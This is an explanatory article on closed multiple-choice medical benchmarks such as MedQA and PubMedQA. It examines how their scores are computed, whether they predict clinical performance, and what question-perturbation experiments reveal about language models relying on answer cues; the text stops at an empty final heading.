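# Closed medical question-answering benchmarks and the questions clinicians really ask

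## What closed medical question sets are and how models score on them

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language. Doctors, nurses and other care professionals use them to look up treatments, think through diagnoses and draft documents. To compare models' medical ability, developers and researchers rely mainly on closed benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with given answer options (A to D, or yes, no and maybe). The model chooses an option, and a program checks the choice against a key. Most of the questions come from medical licensing and entrance exams, and some come from the abstracts of research papers. The best models now answer more than 95% of the best-known set correctly. Researchers disagree about how well such a score reflects a model's skill at answering the questions clinicians ask it at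 work.

One disease is enough to show the difference. Hemophagocytic lymphohistiocytosis (HLH) is a rare and often fatal syndrome in which overactive immune cells damage the body's own tissues and blood cells. An invented exam question about it might run like this:

> A 35-year-old man has had a fever for three weeks. His spleen is enlarged. Blood tests show hemoglobin 7.8 g/dL, platelets 42,000/mm³, ferritin 18,500 ng/mL and fibrinogen 95 mg/dL. A bone marrow biopsy shows macrophages that have engulfed red blood cells. Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?
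>
> (A) Acute promyelocytic leukemia
> (B) Gaucher disease
> (C) Hemophagocytic lymphohistiocytosis
> (D) Thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura

The correct answer, or key, is C. Test writers call the whole question an item and the wrong options distractors. Each distractor fits part of the case (Gaucher disease enlarges the spleen, for instance), but only HLH fits all of it.

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where clinicians type their own questions and choose between two models' answers. One clinician asked for a "Treatment strategy for HLH in a 35yo with negative extensive workup"; the workup had covered cancer, infection, autoimmune disease and genetic causes. This clinician already has the diagnosis that the exam candidate must find. The question has no answer options, and it has no answer key because two hematologists could write different plans that were both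 sound. It also leaves out much of the relevant information, including how sick the patient is, how well the liver works and which drugs the patient has already had. Wu and colleagues say that clinicians rarely have all the information they need to decide on the next step.

*Beyond MedQA* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical tests by these two properties, the information the model receives and the freedom it has in answering. Most datasets combine multiple choice with what the paper calls precise information, a short case in which nearly every detail bears on the answer. Clinical work more often combines incomplete information with open-ended questions, where differently worded answers can all be correct. Some questions fall in between, such as those whose answer is a drug dose or one of about 70,000 diagnosis codes, and a program can still check these answers. A treatment plan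 requires an open-ended evaluation, in which the model writes its own answer and a person or another model judges it.

### The four main sets

Most evaluations of medical models use the same four closed benchmarks. Sayed and Schuldt (2025), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, surveyed the public rankings of these models and found that one of them, the Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard, uses only these four and scores models by their share of correct answers. The developers of GPT-4, Med-PaLM 2 and Meditron also used all four in their own evaluations.

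| Set | Where the questions come from | Choices | Items | Items in the test portion | Best model at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (English part) | US licensing exams and mock exams | 4 | 12,723 | 1,273 | 36.7% |
| MedMCQA | Indian postgraduate entrance exams and mock exams | 4 | 193,155 | 6,150 | 47% |
| PubMedQA (expert-labelled part) | Research abstracts | yes, no, maybe | 1,000 | 500 | 68.1% |
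| MMLU, six medical subjects | Practice and course questions found online | 4 | 1,212 | 1,089 | 48.9% (all 57 subjects) |

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a question set built from real and mock board exams that were free to read online. MedQA also includes questions from mainland China and Taiwan, but quoted scores nearly always refer to the American questions. To stay within fair-use law, the team randomly deleted one wrong option from each American question and shuffled the rest, which raised the chance of guessing correctly from one in five to one in four. The questions are long, averaging about 117 words or word pieces. In a sample of 100, 98 described a patient and then asked for a diagnosis, a treatment, a test or a mechanism.

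MedMCQA items are much shorter, at around 13 words. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), in *MedMCQA*, took them from AIIMS PG and NEET PG, the two exams that Indian doctors sit for places in specialist training, and from collections of mock tests. A typical item offers four ultrasound findings and asks which has the strongest link to an abnormal number of chromosomes. The questions cover 21 subjects. The team removed anything that depended on an image or a table and split the data by exam, with mock tests for training, NEET questions for development and AIIMS questions for the final test. But Google's evaluation of Med-PaLM 2 used 4,183 items, the size of the development portion, so two published MedMCQA scores may come from different exams. The set is still used, for example in *Medmarks* (2026), an open-source suite of medical benchmarks.

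*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) uses research articles whose titles are questions, such as whether statins before bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation afterwards. The model is given the title and the abstract without its conclusion, and it must answer yes, no or maybe. In the statin study, 16% of treated patients developed the arrhythmia against 33% of the others, so the answer is yes. Two medical students, only one of whom could read the conclusions, labelled the 1,000 items and discussed their disagreements. Because the evidence comes with the question, PubMedQA tests the reading of results, mostly numerical ones, more than remembered medicine. A program that always answers "yes" would be right on 55.2% of the labelled items, while a single human reader working without the conclusions scored 78.0%.

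Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU, a general benchmark, in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Students collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions, which cover 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Medical researchers later selected six of these subjects: anatomy, clinical knowledge, college biology, college medicine, medical genetics and professional medicine. The professional medicine questions are practice items for the US licensing exam, so they are similar to those in MedQA. Some of the six subsets are small. Medical genetics has 100 test questions, so a score of 99% means one wrong answer.

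### From a model's answer to a percentage

For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues ended each prompt with the word "Answer" and a colon, then took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rated most probable as the next piece of text as its choice, so the model didn't have to write a sentence. Newer models usually write out their reasoning before answering, and a program then searches the output for a letter.

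That search can go wrong. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, tells each model to finish with "Answer:" and a letter. Its leaderboard page, *MedQA*, reports that Cohere's model Command R+ sometimes left out the letter, and that staff wrote a script to handle other answer formats and checked the remaining cases by hand. The leaderboard still shows Command R+ at 2.65%. Blind guessing would score about 25%, so that figure almost certainly reflects formatting rather than medical knowledge.

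Once the letter is known, the item counts as 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it does not. A public record of such results, Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA*, is simply a grid of 13 models by 1,000 questions with a 1 or a 0 in each cell. Accuracy is the number of correct items divided by the number of all items:

accuracy = correct items / all items

A model that picks the right option on 1,100 of MedQA's 1,273 test items scores 86.4%. Nobody grades the reasoning behind the answers. Choosing a wrong option that would kill the patient lowers the score as much as choosing one that is nearly right, and a model gets no credit for pointing out that the case leaves something open.

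A model's score also depends on the procedure used to produce its answers. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) tried a method in which Google's medical model, Med-PaLM 2, wrote 11 draft answers to each question, read them and wrote 33 revised answers, from which the final answer was chosen by vote. This is a legitimate way to get the most out of a model, but a clinician who types a question normally reads one answer.

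### MedQA scores since 2020

MedQA was very hard for machines when it came out. The best system of 2020, a language model with extra training on biomedical papers, scored 36.7%, barely ahead of a simple text search through medical textbooks at 36.1%.

Much larger general models changed this within about three years. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 60.2%. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, December 2022) reported 67.6% for Flan-PaLM, a general Google model trained to follow instructions. This was more than 17 points above the previous record. Med-PaLM, the medical version that the same team derived from Flan-PaLM, scored 67.2%, though many accounts credit it with Flan-PaLM's 67.6%. By May 2023, Med-PaLM 2 had reached 86.5%, and the base version of GPT-4, without any medical training, had reached 86.1%. Scores on the other sets rose too. Flan-PaLM's 79.0%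 on PubMedQA was already slightly above the single human reader's score.

*Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) cites a score of 96% for o1-preview, a model OpenAI released in September 2024 that reasons at length before answering. The top score has hardly changed since. On 16 April 2026, Vals AI listed OpenAI's o1 first with 96.52%, followed by GPT 5.1 with 96.38% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 96.37%. Vals AI has since archived the test as saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished, and no longer runs new releases on it.

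The 2026 scores are not exactly comparable with the older ones, because Vals AI drew its own sample of 2,000 MedQA questions and also ran versions with racial stereotypes about the patient added. The difference looks small for GPT-3.5, which scored 58.47% in the Vals AI test and 60.2% earlier. It is larger for o1-preview, which scored 93.01% in the Vals AI test, against the 96% that Kim and Yoon cite. That three-point gap exceeds the 0.71 points separating the eleven best models on the Vals AI list, so their ranking there is not a safe basis for choosing among them.

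### Why these sets became the standard

Researchers use closed question sets mostly because they are easy to score. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that free text is "notoriously difficult to evaluate" and has no standard measure, so they made a test that is simple to score. Programs can compare a written answer with a reference answer by counting shared words, but these counts often disagree with human judgment. Human judgment is slow. To rate the long answers of Med-PaLM 2, Singhal and colleagues needed a pool of 15 physicians in three countries and had at least three people rate each answer. Anyone with access to a model can run the MedQA test items without a doctor and repeat the test later with the same answer key.

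It also helps that every practicing physician in the country has passed a licensing exam, and that people who have never heard of a benchmark have some idea what a pass mark means. Kim and Yoon call MedQA the de facto benchmark in medicine and note that researchers have often treated higher MedQA scores as progress in medical models generally.

PubMedQA's first author, Qiao Jin, makes a reasonable case in a blog post for keeping such tests as a first filter. He argues that a model that cannot pass MedQA should not go on to clinical evaluation, just as a student who fails the licensing exam is not allowed to treat patients. He concedes that real life doesn't offer answer options and that a model can choose the right one through faulty reasoning. His argument supports using the exams as a minimum requirement, but not using them to rank models that have all passed.

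The developers of early medical models did not treat exam scores as sufficient either. In their 2022 study, Singhal and colleagues also had clinicians judge long answers to health questions from the public. The clinicians found that 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's answers agreed with scientific consensus, compared with 92.6% of Med-PaLM's and 92.9% of those written by other clinicians. Flan-PaLM scored less than half a point higher than Med-PaLM on MedQA, so nobody could have predicted this difference from the exam scores. The comparison is limited evidence, however, because Med-PaLM's extra training targeted long answers and the questions came from laypeople.

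### Three claims against closed benchmarks

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a systematic review of 39 benchmarks, raises doubt about whether passing medical exams amounts to competent practice. That question is too broad to test directly, so it helps to break it into three claims that need different kinds of evidence.

One claim is that closed sets reward benchmark-specific performance, meaning gains that come from features of the test and do not carry over to other tasks. A model might pick up hints from the answer options, benefit from training on thousands of similar questions, or have seen the exact questions before. Vals AI points out that MedQA has been public since 2020 and could be in the training data of the models it tests. Researchers can check this claim by altering the questions or the training and seeing how the score changes.

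Another claim is that clinicians ask different kinds of questions from those in the benchmarks. Only about a third of the queries that Wu and colleagues collected resembled factual-recall questions. Testing this claim requires comparing records of what clinicians type with what the benchmarks contain.

The last claim is that models rank differently on exams than on clinical work. This claim matters most to a hospital choosing a model, and it does not follow from the other two. Even if clinicians' questions look nothing like an exam, the model with the best exam score might still answer them best, because one general ability could determine both results. Hints in exam questions could also raise every model's score by the same five points, which would leave the ranking unchanged. Testing the claim requires comparing the same models on both kinds of task.

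## When an exam score can stand for clinical ability

To practice medicine in the United States, a doctor needs a medical degree and passing scores on a three-step licensing exam, the USMLE. Candidates don't treat real patients in the exam, so the scores are useful to state licensing boards only if people who score higher also tend to give better care. Researchers have tested this link for doctors, and the debate over model benchmarks is largely about whether the same link holds for models.

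### What exam scores predict in doctors

Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, matched the exam scores of 1,744 physicians with the records of 150,907 patients hospitalized in Pennsylvania with one of five common conditions, such as pneumonia or heart failure. Patients whose physician scored one standard deviation higher had 6% lower odds of dying in hospital (95% interval, 1% to 11%). The study comes from the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which co-sponsors the exam and so has an interest in the result.

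*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared a later written exam, for certification in internal medicine, with the ratings that supervisors give at the end of training. Among 6,898 new hospital doctors, those in the top quarter on the exam had 8% fewer patient deaths within seven days than those in the bottom quarter. The supervisors' ratings showed no such association, even though the supervisors had seen these doctors at work.

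Exam scores are a much weaker guide to how doctors deal with people. One study of emergency medicine trainees, summarized in *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance*, found correlations of only 0.02 to 0.12 between USMLE Step 2 scores and supervisors' ratings, with the weakest for professionalism and communication. The ratings may be poor measures, as Gray and colleagues' findings might suggest, or the exam may not measure these skills.

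### Why the link may not hold for a model

Every doctor in these studies had been through medical school and supervised practice. *How Can the Clinical Aptitude of AI Assistants Be Assayed?* points out that medical schools and hospitals use exams alongside practical tests and years of mandatory experience. An exam can leave out history-taking, physical examination and knowing when to ask for help because other parts of the training teach and check them. The score then distinguishes between people who all have these skills to some degree.

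A language model has had no such training. In the HLH case, a young doctor who picks HLH from four options has almost certainly spent time on wards and learned there to check liver function before choosing a drug. A model could pick the same option because it has read many texts in which high ferritin and low fibrinogen appear next to the name of the disease. The model may also be very good at asking about the liver, but its correct answer is no evidence of that. The data on doctors can't provide that evidence either, because they come from people who learned both skills together.

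Some evidence suggests that language models' abilities are less closely linked than a single score implies. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites a factor analysis, which looks for groups of test scores that rise and fall together. The analysis found several separate abilities in language models, including reasoning and comprehension.

In February 2023, after several studies had tried ChatGPT on exam questions, the USMLE's sponsors wrote in NBME's *USMLE Program Discusses ChatGPT* (2023) that the evidence did not yet support claims that AI could pass. This was partly because the studies had not fully represented everything the exam tests. The sponsors also expected models to improve dramatically, and the models have since done so.

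### What a benchmark would have to show

Psychologists call something that can't be measured directly, such as depression or intelligence, a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score measures the construct it is taken to measure. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue that the construct validity of medical benchmarks should have to be shown with data. They describe three kinds of evidence for it, using the Beck Depression Inventory, a depression questionnaire from the 1960s, as a worked example.

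A test has criterion validity if its scores correlate with an outcome outside the test. For the questionnaire, that outcome could be a psychiatrist's diagnosis or a later suicide attempt. For MedQA, it could be a model's accuracy in diagnosing real patients.

Content validity is how fully a test covers what it is meant to measure. A 1982 study compared the questionnaire with the nine official criteria for depression and found that it covered six, partly covered two and left out agitation. Researchers could check a medical benchmark the same way, by comparing the diseases, drugs and tasks in its items with those in a hospital's records.

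The third kind, construct validity in its older and narrower sense, concerns what causes some test-takers to score higher than others. If MedQA measures diagnostic reasoning, models should rank in much the same order on MedQA and on real diagnoses. Their order may differ for summarizing notes, which is a different skill. It is therefore unfair to fault a test of diagnosis for not predicting everything a clinician might want. But developers who cite a MedQA score as proof of general clinical skill are claiming more than the test was built to support.

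The psychologist Samuel Messick later treated all of these as evidence on a single question, whether a particular interpretation of the score is sound. On that view, validity depends on how the score is interpreted, so an exam that is valid for licensing doctors may not be valid for choosing software.

Few benchmark developers do this work thoroughly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds and found that 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity. That count is generous because it includes benchmarks whose developers merely suggested that their design better captured what users want.

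### MedQA checked against hospital records

Alaa and colleagues also tried their proposal on MedQA, using records from a large academic medical center. They translated each question's correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, into a standard medical code. They then searched for 10 physician notes with the same drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan section. This gave every exam question a set of real cases that required the same knowledge but had no answer options.

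For each of seven models they reported accuracy on MedQA, accuracy on the hospital cases, and a figure they call α:

α = P(correct on the real case | correct on the matching exam item)

If the exam predicted practice perfectly, α would be close to 1, but the highest value was 0.56. Alaa and colleagues note that α was little higher than each model's overall accuracy on the hospital cases, and they conclude that a correct exam answer does not strongly predict a correct clinical decision.

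That comparison understates the exam's predictive value, because overall accuracy already includes the cases that α describes. A more informative comparison is between α and accuracy on the cases whose exam item the model got wrong. The paper does not report the second figure, so the last column here gives an approximate value, calculated on the assumption that overall accuracy covers the same matched cases.

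| Model | MedQA | Hospital cases | Cases whose exam item was right (α) | Cases whose exam item was wrong (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

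Four of the seven models did more than twice as well on cases where they had answered the exam item correctly. For those models, at least, the exam item measured knowledge that mattered in the hospital notes. GPT-4's performance on the cases was almost the same whether or not it had answered the exam item correctly.

The models' rankings on MedQA and on the hospital cases were essentially unrelated, with a Spearman's rho of about −0.04. Llama 3 was sixth of seven on MedQA and first on the hospital cases, while GPT-4 was second on MedQA and sixth on the cases. With only seven models this is weak evidence, and GPT-4's result is hard to interpret because it often gave no answer on the real notes. Without GPT-4, rho is still only about 0.12.

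The test has other weaknesses that Alaa and colleagues acknowledge. Two patients who receive the same drug may have little else in common, so matching by answer is a crude way to find similar cases. Real notes also contain far more medical concepts than exam vignettes, many of them irrelevant to the decision, and these may lead a model to the wrong answer even when it has the medical knowledge required. And since the answer key was the drug the physician had recorded, a different but equally sound drug would presumably have counted as a mistake. The paper presents the experiment as a proof of concept, which seems right. Larger comparisons have since found a closer relation between benchmark scores and clinical performance, such as the correlation of 0.59 that Kim and Yoon report.

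Alaa and colleagues want hospitals to run such checks routinely. A hospital would test a public benchmark against its own records and publish only a validation score, so no patient data would leave the hospital. Benchmarks themselves would then be ranked on leaderboards. Some critics would rather abandon fixed benchmarks and study how models affect clinicians' decisions, or use simulated conversations. Alaa and colleagues reply that most researchers cannot embed a model in a health system, and that simulated conversations are also constructed tests that need validation.

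### The wrong task, as well as the wrong patients

Deborah Raji, a Berkeley computer scientist and coauthor of that paper, made a broader case with other colleagues in *NEJM AI* in February 2025. According to Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, they argue that exam benchmarks distract the field. Most evaluations test medical knowledge, and very few test whether a model can write a prescription, summarize a conversation or talk with a patient. One review of evaluation studies found that only 5% used real patient data. Because the exams reflect what physicians know, they also poorly represent the knowledge of nurses and other staff.

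In an interview with Science News, Raji goes further and says that even for real doctors, multiple-choice questions "are not indicative of their actual performance." That claim is too strong, given the mortality studies. But her main argument doesn't depend on it, because it is about the difference between the test and the job. If a hospital buys a model to summarize notes, a knowledge test will not show how the model fails at summarizing, however well the test predicts doctors' performance. Raji proposes collecting the queries people type during pilot projects, asking hospitals how they use the systems, and having testers deliberately try to make the models fail.

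### What people and models find hard

A model that performs like a very good human candidate should do worst on the questions people find hardest, though still better than people do. García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, using 839 valid four-option items from the January 2026 exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They ran GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models, each with a neutral prompt and with one that cast the model as an expert, for a total of 12 configurations. The best configuration, GPT-5.2 at high effort, answered 94.8% of the items correctly.

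Across the 828 items where the comparison was possible, the share of human candidates who answered correctly correlated with the share of configurations that did (Spearman's rho 0.40, 95% interval 0.34 to 0.45).

This correlation is hard to interpret on its own because all 12 configurations answered 668 of the items correctly, and that many ties at the maximum will make the correlation low whatever the cause. So the team simulated what would happen if people and models shared one scale of difficulty. They took each item's difficulty from the human results and gave the models a uniform advantage just large enough to reproduce their actual average score. Over 2,000 runs, the expected correlation was 0.63, and no run produced one as low as 0.40. The simulation also predicted about 51 items that most candidates would miss and every configuration would get right, compared with 147 in the actual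 results.

The models' mistakes looked similar to the candidates'. When a configuration answered incorrectly, it chose the wrong option most popular with the candidates 63.7% of the time, negligibly different from the 64.9% expected from the candidates' own choices.

García-Hidalgo and colleagues are careful not to overstate this result. They studied one year's exams and ran 12 configurations once each, all using models from two companies. They did not test for contamination, so some of the questions may have resembled training material. The simulation rules out a single shared scale with a uniform advantage, but other single-scale explanations remain possible. Healthcademia, a company that funded the study, sells a chatbot that the team also tested but kept out of the main analysis.

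A model isn't necessarily clinically weak just because the questions hardest for it differ from those hardest for people. A senior cardiologist would probably also get different questions wrong from a new graduate, and would still be the better doctor for a heart problem. The finding is evidence against interpreting a model's 95% as if a person had scored it, but, as the team acknowledges, it doesn't show how the model would do with patients.

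### What guessing adds to a score

Every closed item can be answered correctly by luck. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly among n options on the rest. Its expected score is

score = k + (1 − k) / n

If a model can answer 60% of four-option questions (k = 0.60) and picks at random on the rest, its score will be 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70, or 70%, on average.

Guessing matters less for today's best models. By the same formula, a score of 95% corresponds to knowing 93.3% of the answers, so luck adds less than two points. Guessing also shrinks the differences between models' scores by a quarter, since 10 points of extra knowledge add only 7.5 points to the score. It doesn't change the models' order as long as they all guess blindly.

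Blind guessing inflates a score the least. If the model in the example can rule out two distractors on every question it doesn't know, it scores 80%. Some correct answers can also be guessed without medical knowledge. On the Spanish exams, always picking the longest option was right 34.6% of the time, against 25% for chance. García-Hidalgo and colleagues found no clear sign that the models relied on such cues. But Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, conclude that ordinary multiple-choice scores are not a reliable guide to medical competence.

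The Spanish exam for doctors corrects for blind guessing. Candidates gain three points for a correct answer and lose one for a wrong answer, so a pure guess among four options scores zero on average (0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0). The usual accuracy score for models has no such penalty, although a clinician who reads a confident wrong answer may well be worse off for it.

### Small leads near the top

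The items in a benchmark are a sample of all the questions someone could have written. Another sample of the same kind would give a slightly different score. For a score p on n items, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model scores 95% on 500 items, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 500), or about 1.9 points either way. Its accuracy on such questions in general could plausibly be from 93% to 97%. At the same score, the margin is 1.2 points on MedQA's 1,273 test items and more than four points on the 100 medical genetics questions in MMLU.

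The difference between two models' scores carries the uncertainty of both. If each model answered its own random sample of questions, each would need roughly 3,300 questions before a gap between 95% and 96% exceeded the margin of error. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces that number, because only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong count toward the difference. Even so, a half-point lead on a test of ordinary size is weak evidence that one model is better.

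On the Spanish exams, GPT-5.2 at high effort scored 94.8% (interval 93.0% to 96.1%), and Claude Opus 4.5 with the same neutral prompt scored 93.4% (91.6% to 94.9%). Claude Haiku 4.5 was clearly behind at 85.2%. The exams could therefore identify a weaker model, but the overlapping intervals at the top gave little basis for choosing among the strongest. Readers of most benchmark papers cannot make this judgment, because Bean and colleagues found that only 16% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

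### What closed items do well

Exam questions are still useful because they efficiently reveal gaps in a model's knowledge across thousands of topics. A model that doesn't know which drugs treat HLH, for example, cannot write a sound treatment plan unless it looks them up. The studies of doctors and their patients support the idea that this kind of knowledge matters for care. So does the hospital-record test, at least for the models that did much better on cases whose exam item they had answered correctly.

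Closed items also spare researchers the disagreement between graders that open-ended evaluation cannot avoid, because two people who use the same answer key will always get the same score. García-Hidalgo and colleagues had two Claude models judge written explanations, including whether a wrong answer could harm a patient. The models' agreement on danger, measured by a statistic called kappa that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.38. Of the errors each model read, one flagged 6.3% as potentially dangerous and the other flagged 11.7%.

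An answer key doesn't remove all disagreement, because someone has to write it. Faculty experts agreed with the official key on 97% of the Spanish medicine questions but on only 88.1% of the psychology questions. Still, any dispute over the key happens once and in public, and every model is then scored against the same answers.

Like Jin's case for exams as a first filter, this defense works better for low scores than for high ones. A high score may not even carry over to another exam. Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, recalls that OpenEvidence, a company whose AI tool answers clinicians' questions, announced a perfect score on the USMLE, and wonders whether people would have dismissed a bad result as unrepresentative. García-Hidalgo and colleagues recorded 142 correct answers out of 172 (82.6%) for OpenEvidence on the Spanish medicine exam. The two scores are not directly comparable,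 because the Spanish exam was in a different language and the run left out 31 of its questions. But a buyer who had seen only the USMLE score would have expected a better result on the Spanish exam.

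## Experiments that change the exam questions

Suppose someone replaces option C, the correct answer to the HLH question, with "None of the other answers". The patient and the disease stay the same. A doctor who recognized HLH will look for it, fail to find it and choose "none". A candidate who picked HLH only because it often appears next to high ferritin can no longer use that association to find the answer.

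In many experiments, researchers change something in an exam question that shouldn't matter to a competent doctor, then compare models' scores on both versions. If the scores hold up, the models probably used medical knowledge, but if they fall, part of the original score may have been specific to the benchmark.

That conclusion follows only if the altered question is no harder than the original for someone who knows the medicine. Researchers could check this by giving both versions to doctors, but most have not.

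### When the right answer is missing

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran the "none" experiment on MedQA. They drew 100 questions, replaced the correct option in each with "none", and asked a clinician whether "none" was now the right choice. They kept the 68 questions for which it was. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, answered the original and changed versions of these questions.

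| Model | Original questions | "None" as the right answer | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The two models whose scores dropped least, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The sizes of the drops are uncertain because there were so few questions. DeepSeek-R1 answered six fewer questions correctly, and the 95% interval for its drop runs from about 3 to 19 points.

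Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that the models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. Another explanation for at least part of the drops is that the changed questions are harder. Exam questions ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, so a candidate can succeed by comparing the options with each other. When the best option is removed, the candidate has to decide whether the best remaining one is good enough. Doctors would probably lose points too, but the study didn't test any, so the size of their drop is unknown.

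Another weakness of the test is that "none" was always correct, so a program that always chose it would have scored 100%. Lasik and colleagues saw something similar when they made the same change to Polish exams. MediPhi, a small medical model, improved from 33.5% to 61.0% on the Polish licensing exam for doctors but fell from 63.5% to 20.1% on the English-language version. The team attributes this to MediPhi's tendency to choose "none" in Polish. A better design would also include questions where "none" is listed but wrong, so that always choosing it or always avoiding it wouldn't help a model.

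The other 20 models in the Polish study all did worse, some much worse. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 82.6% to 14.1% on the English-language exam, a loss of 68 points compared with 38 in the MedQA experiment. The Polish exams have different questions, with five options instead of four. But most models in the Polish study also had to answer with a letter straight away, whereas Bedi and colleagues let them reason first. The size of the drop probably depends a good deal on that choice, and clinicians normally let a model explain its answer.

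In *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether eight models could recognize when a question had no correct option. One version of the test added "None of the above" to the options, and the other only mentioned in the instructions that none of the options might be correct. The questions came from samples of 100 from four exam-style sets, including MedQA, and were limited to those that every model in a group had originally answered correctly. All eight models often chose a wrong option when no correct one was available. When only the instructions mentioned this possibility, most models recognized the missing answer less than 40% of the time.

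Every question in this study had first been answered correctly, so scores could only fall, and some loss was likely from chance alone. But chance can't explain the loss of more than 60% of the correct answers, especially since each answer was the majority of five attempts. Wen and colleagues consider the habit dangerous in software that helps clinicians make decisions, because a real case may fit none of the choices offered. That worry is reasonable even if some doctors have the same habit. The team expects people to cope well with such changes but did not test this.

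### Questions about an organ that does not exist

Another way to separate knowledge from test-taking skill is to ask about an invented subject. For *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) had a physician invent an organ, the Glianorex, with its own anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the physician's notes into a textbook of about 35,000 words. They then wrote a total of 488 exam questions from the textbooks and translated them into French. The models taking the test had no access to the textbooks, so with four options per question, they should have scored about 25%.

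The models averaged 63.8%. Two physicians who had taken parts of the US licensing exam within the past five years answered 100 of the questions and scored 27% each, about what guessing would give. Both reported resorting to guessing.

A model that knew 52% of the answers and guessed blindly on the rest would score 64% by the guessing formula. Since there is nothing to know about the Glianorex, the questions must have contained clues to the answers. Griot and colleagues looked more closely at one model, DeepSeek-V3, partly by showing it only the options. They found that many of its correct choices relied on shallow cues, test-taking strategies and made-up reasoning. This fits earlier work outside medicine, cited by Lasik and colleagues, in which models that saw only the options beat the baseline in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 33 points.

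The Glianorex result is the clearest evidence that models can pass an exam by using its cues, but the 64% should not be applied to MedQA, because language models wrote the Glianorex questions. One language model may easily spot the option that another wrote as the correct answer, and using two question writers and shuffling the options doesn't remove this problem. Professional exam writers try to avoid such cues, and the small gain from picking the longest option on the Spanish exams suggests that they have some success.

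Even if the cues in MedQA were as strong as those in the Glianorex questions, they would help only with the questions a model can't answer from knowledge. A model that knows 80% of the answers would score 85% by guessing blindly on the rest, or about 93% (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.64) by using the cues. Those eight points would matter a great deal in a comparison of leading models, but most of the score would still come from knowledge.

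The format also hid information that the models could have given a user. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that when ChatGPT was asked whether it could be wrong after answering a Glianorex question, it pointed out that the organ is fictional. It did the same for a disease that the paper's author had made up. A clinician would find that reply far more useful than the letter of an answer option.

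### Brand names for generic ones

Doctors know that a brand name and a generic name, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen, can refer to the same drug. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic drug names with brand names in 378 MedQA and 348 MedMCQA questions. Two physicians reviewed the swaps and removed any that made a question inaccurate or ambiguous. The models' accuracy fell by 4% on average, and by between 1% and 10% depending on the model. Llama 3 70B dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%. Commercial models generally lost less than open ones.

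The team also tested the models directly on matching brand names to generic drugs, again with multiple-choice questions. The larger models were right more than 97% of the time. They could evidently match the two names, yet their answers to some exam questions still changed when one name replaced the other. Of all these experiments, the name swap comes closest to changing a question without changing its medical content.

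Even here the altered questions may be slightly harder, because generic names contain information. Many drugs ending in -pril lower blood pressure by the same mechanism, and those ending in -olol are mostly beta blockers. Brand names usually give no such hint. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) reports that the research institute's own model, Olmo 3, showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge for 51–59% of the tested drugs. For another 12–18%, the model seemed to be working from the name's prefix or ending. Medical students use these endings too, and a doctor who had never prescribed a particular brand could well have trouble with it, so people's scores might also drop by a few points.

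### Missing images and borrowed options

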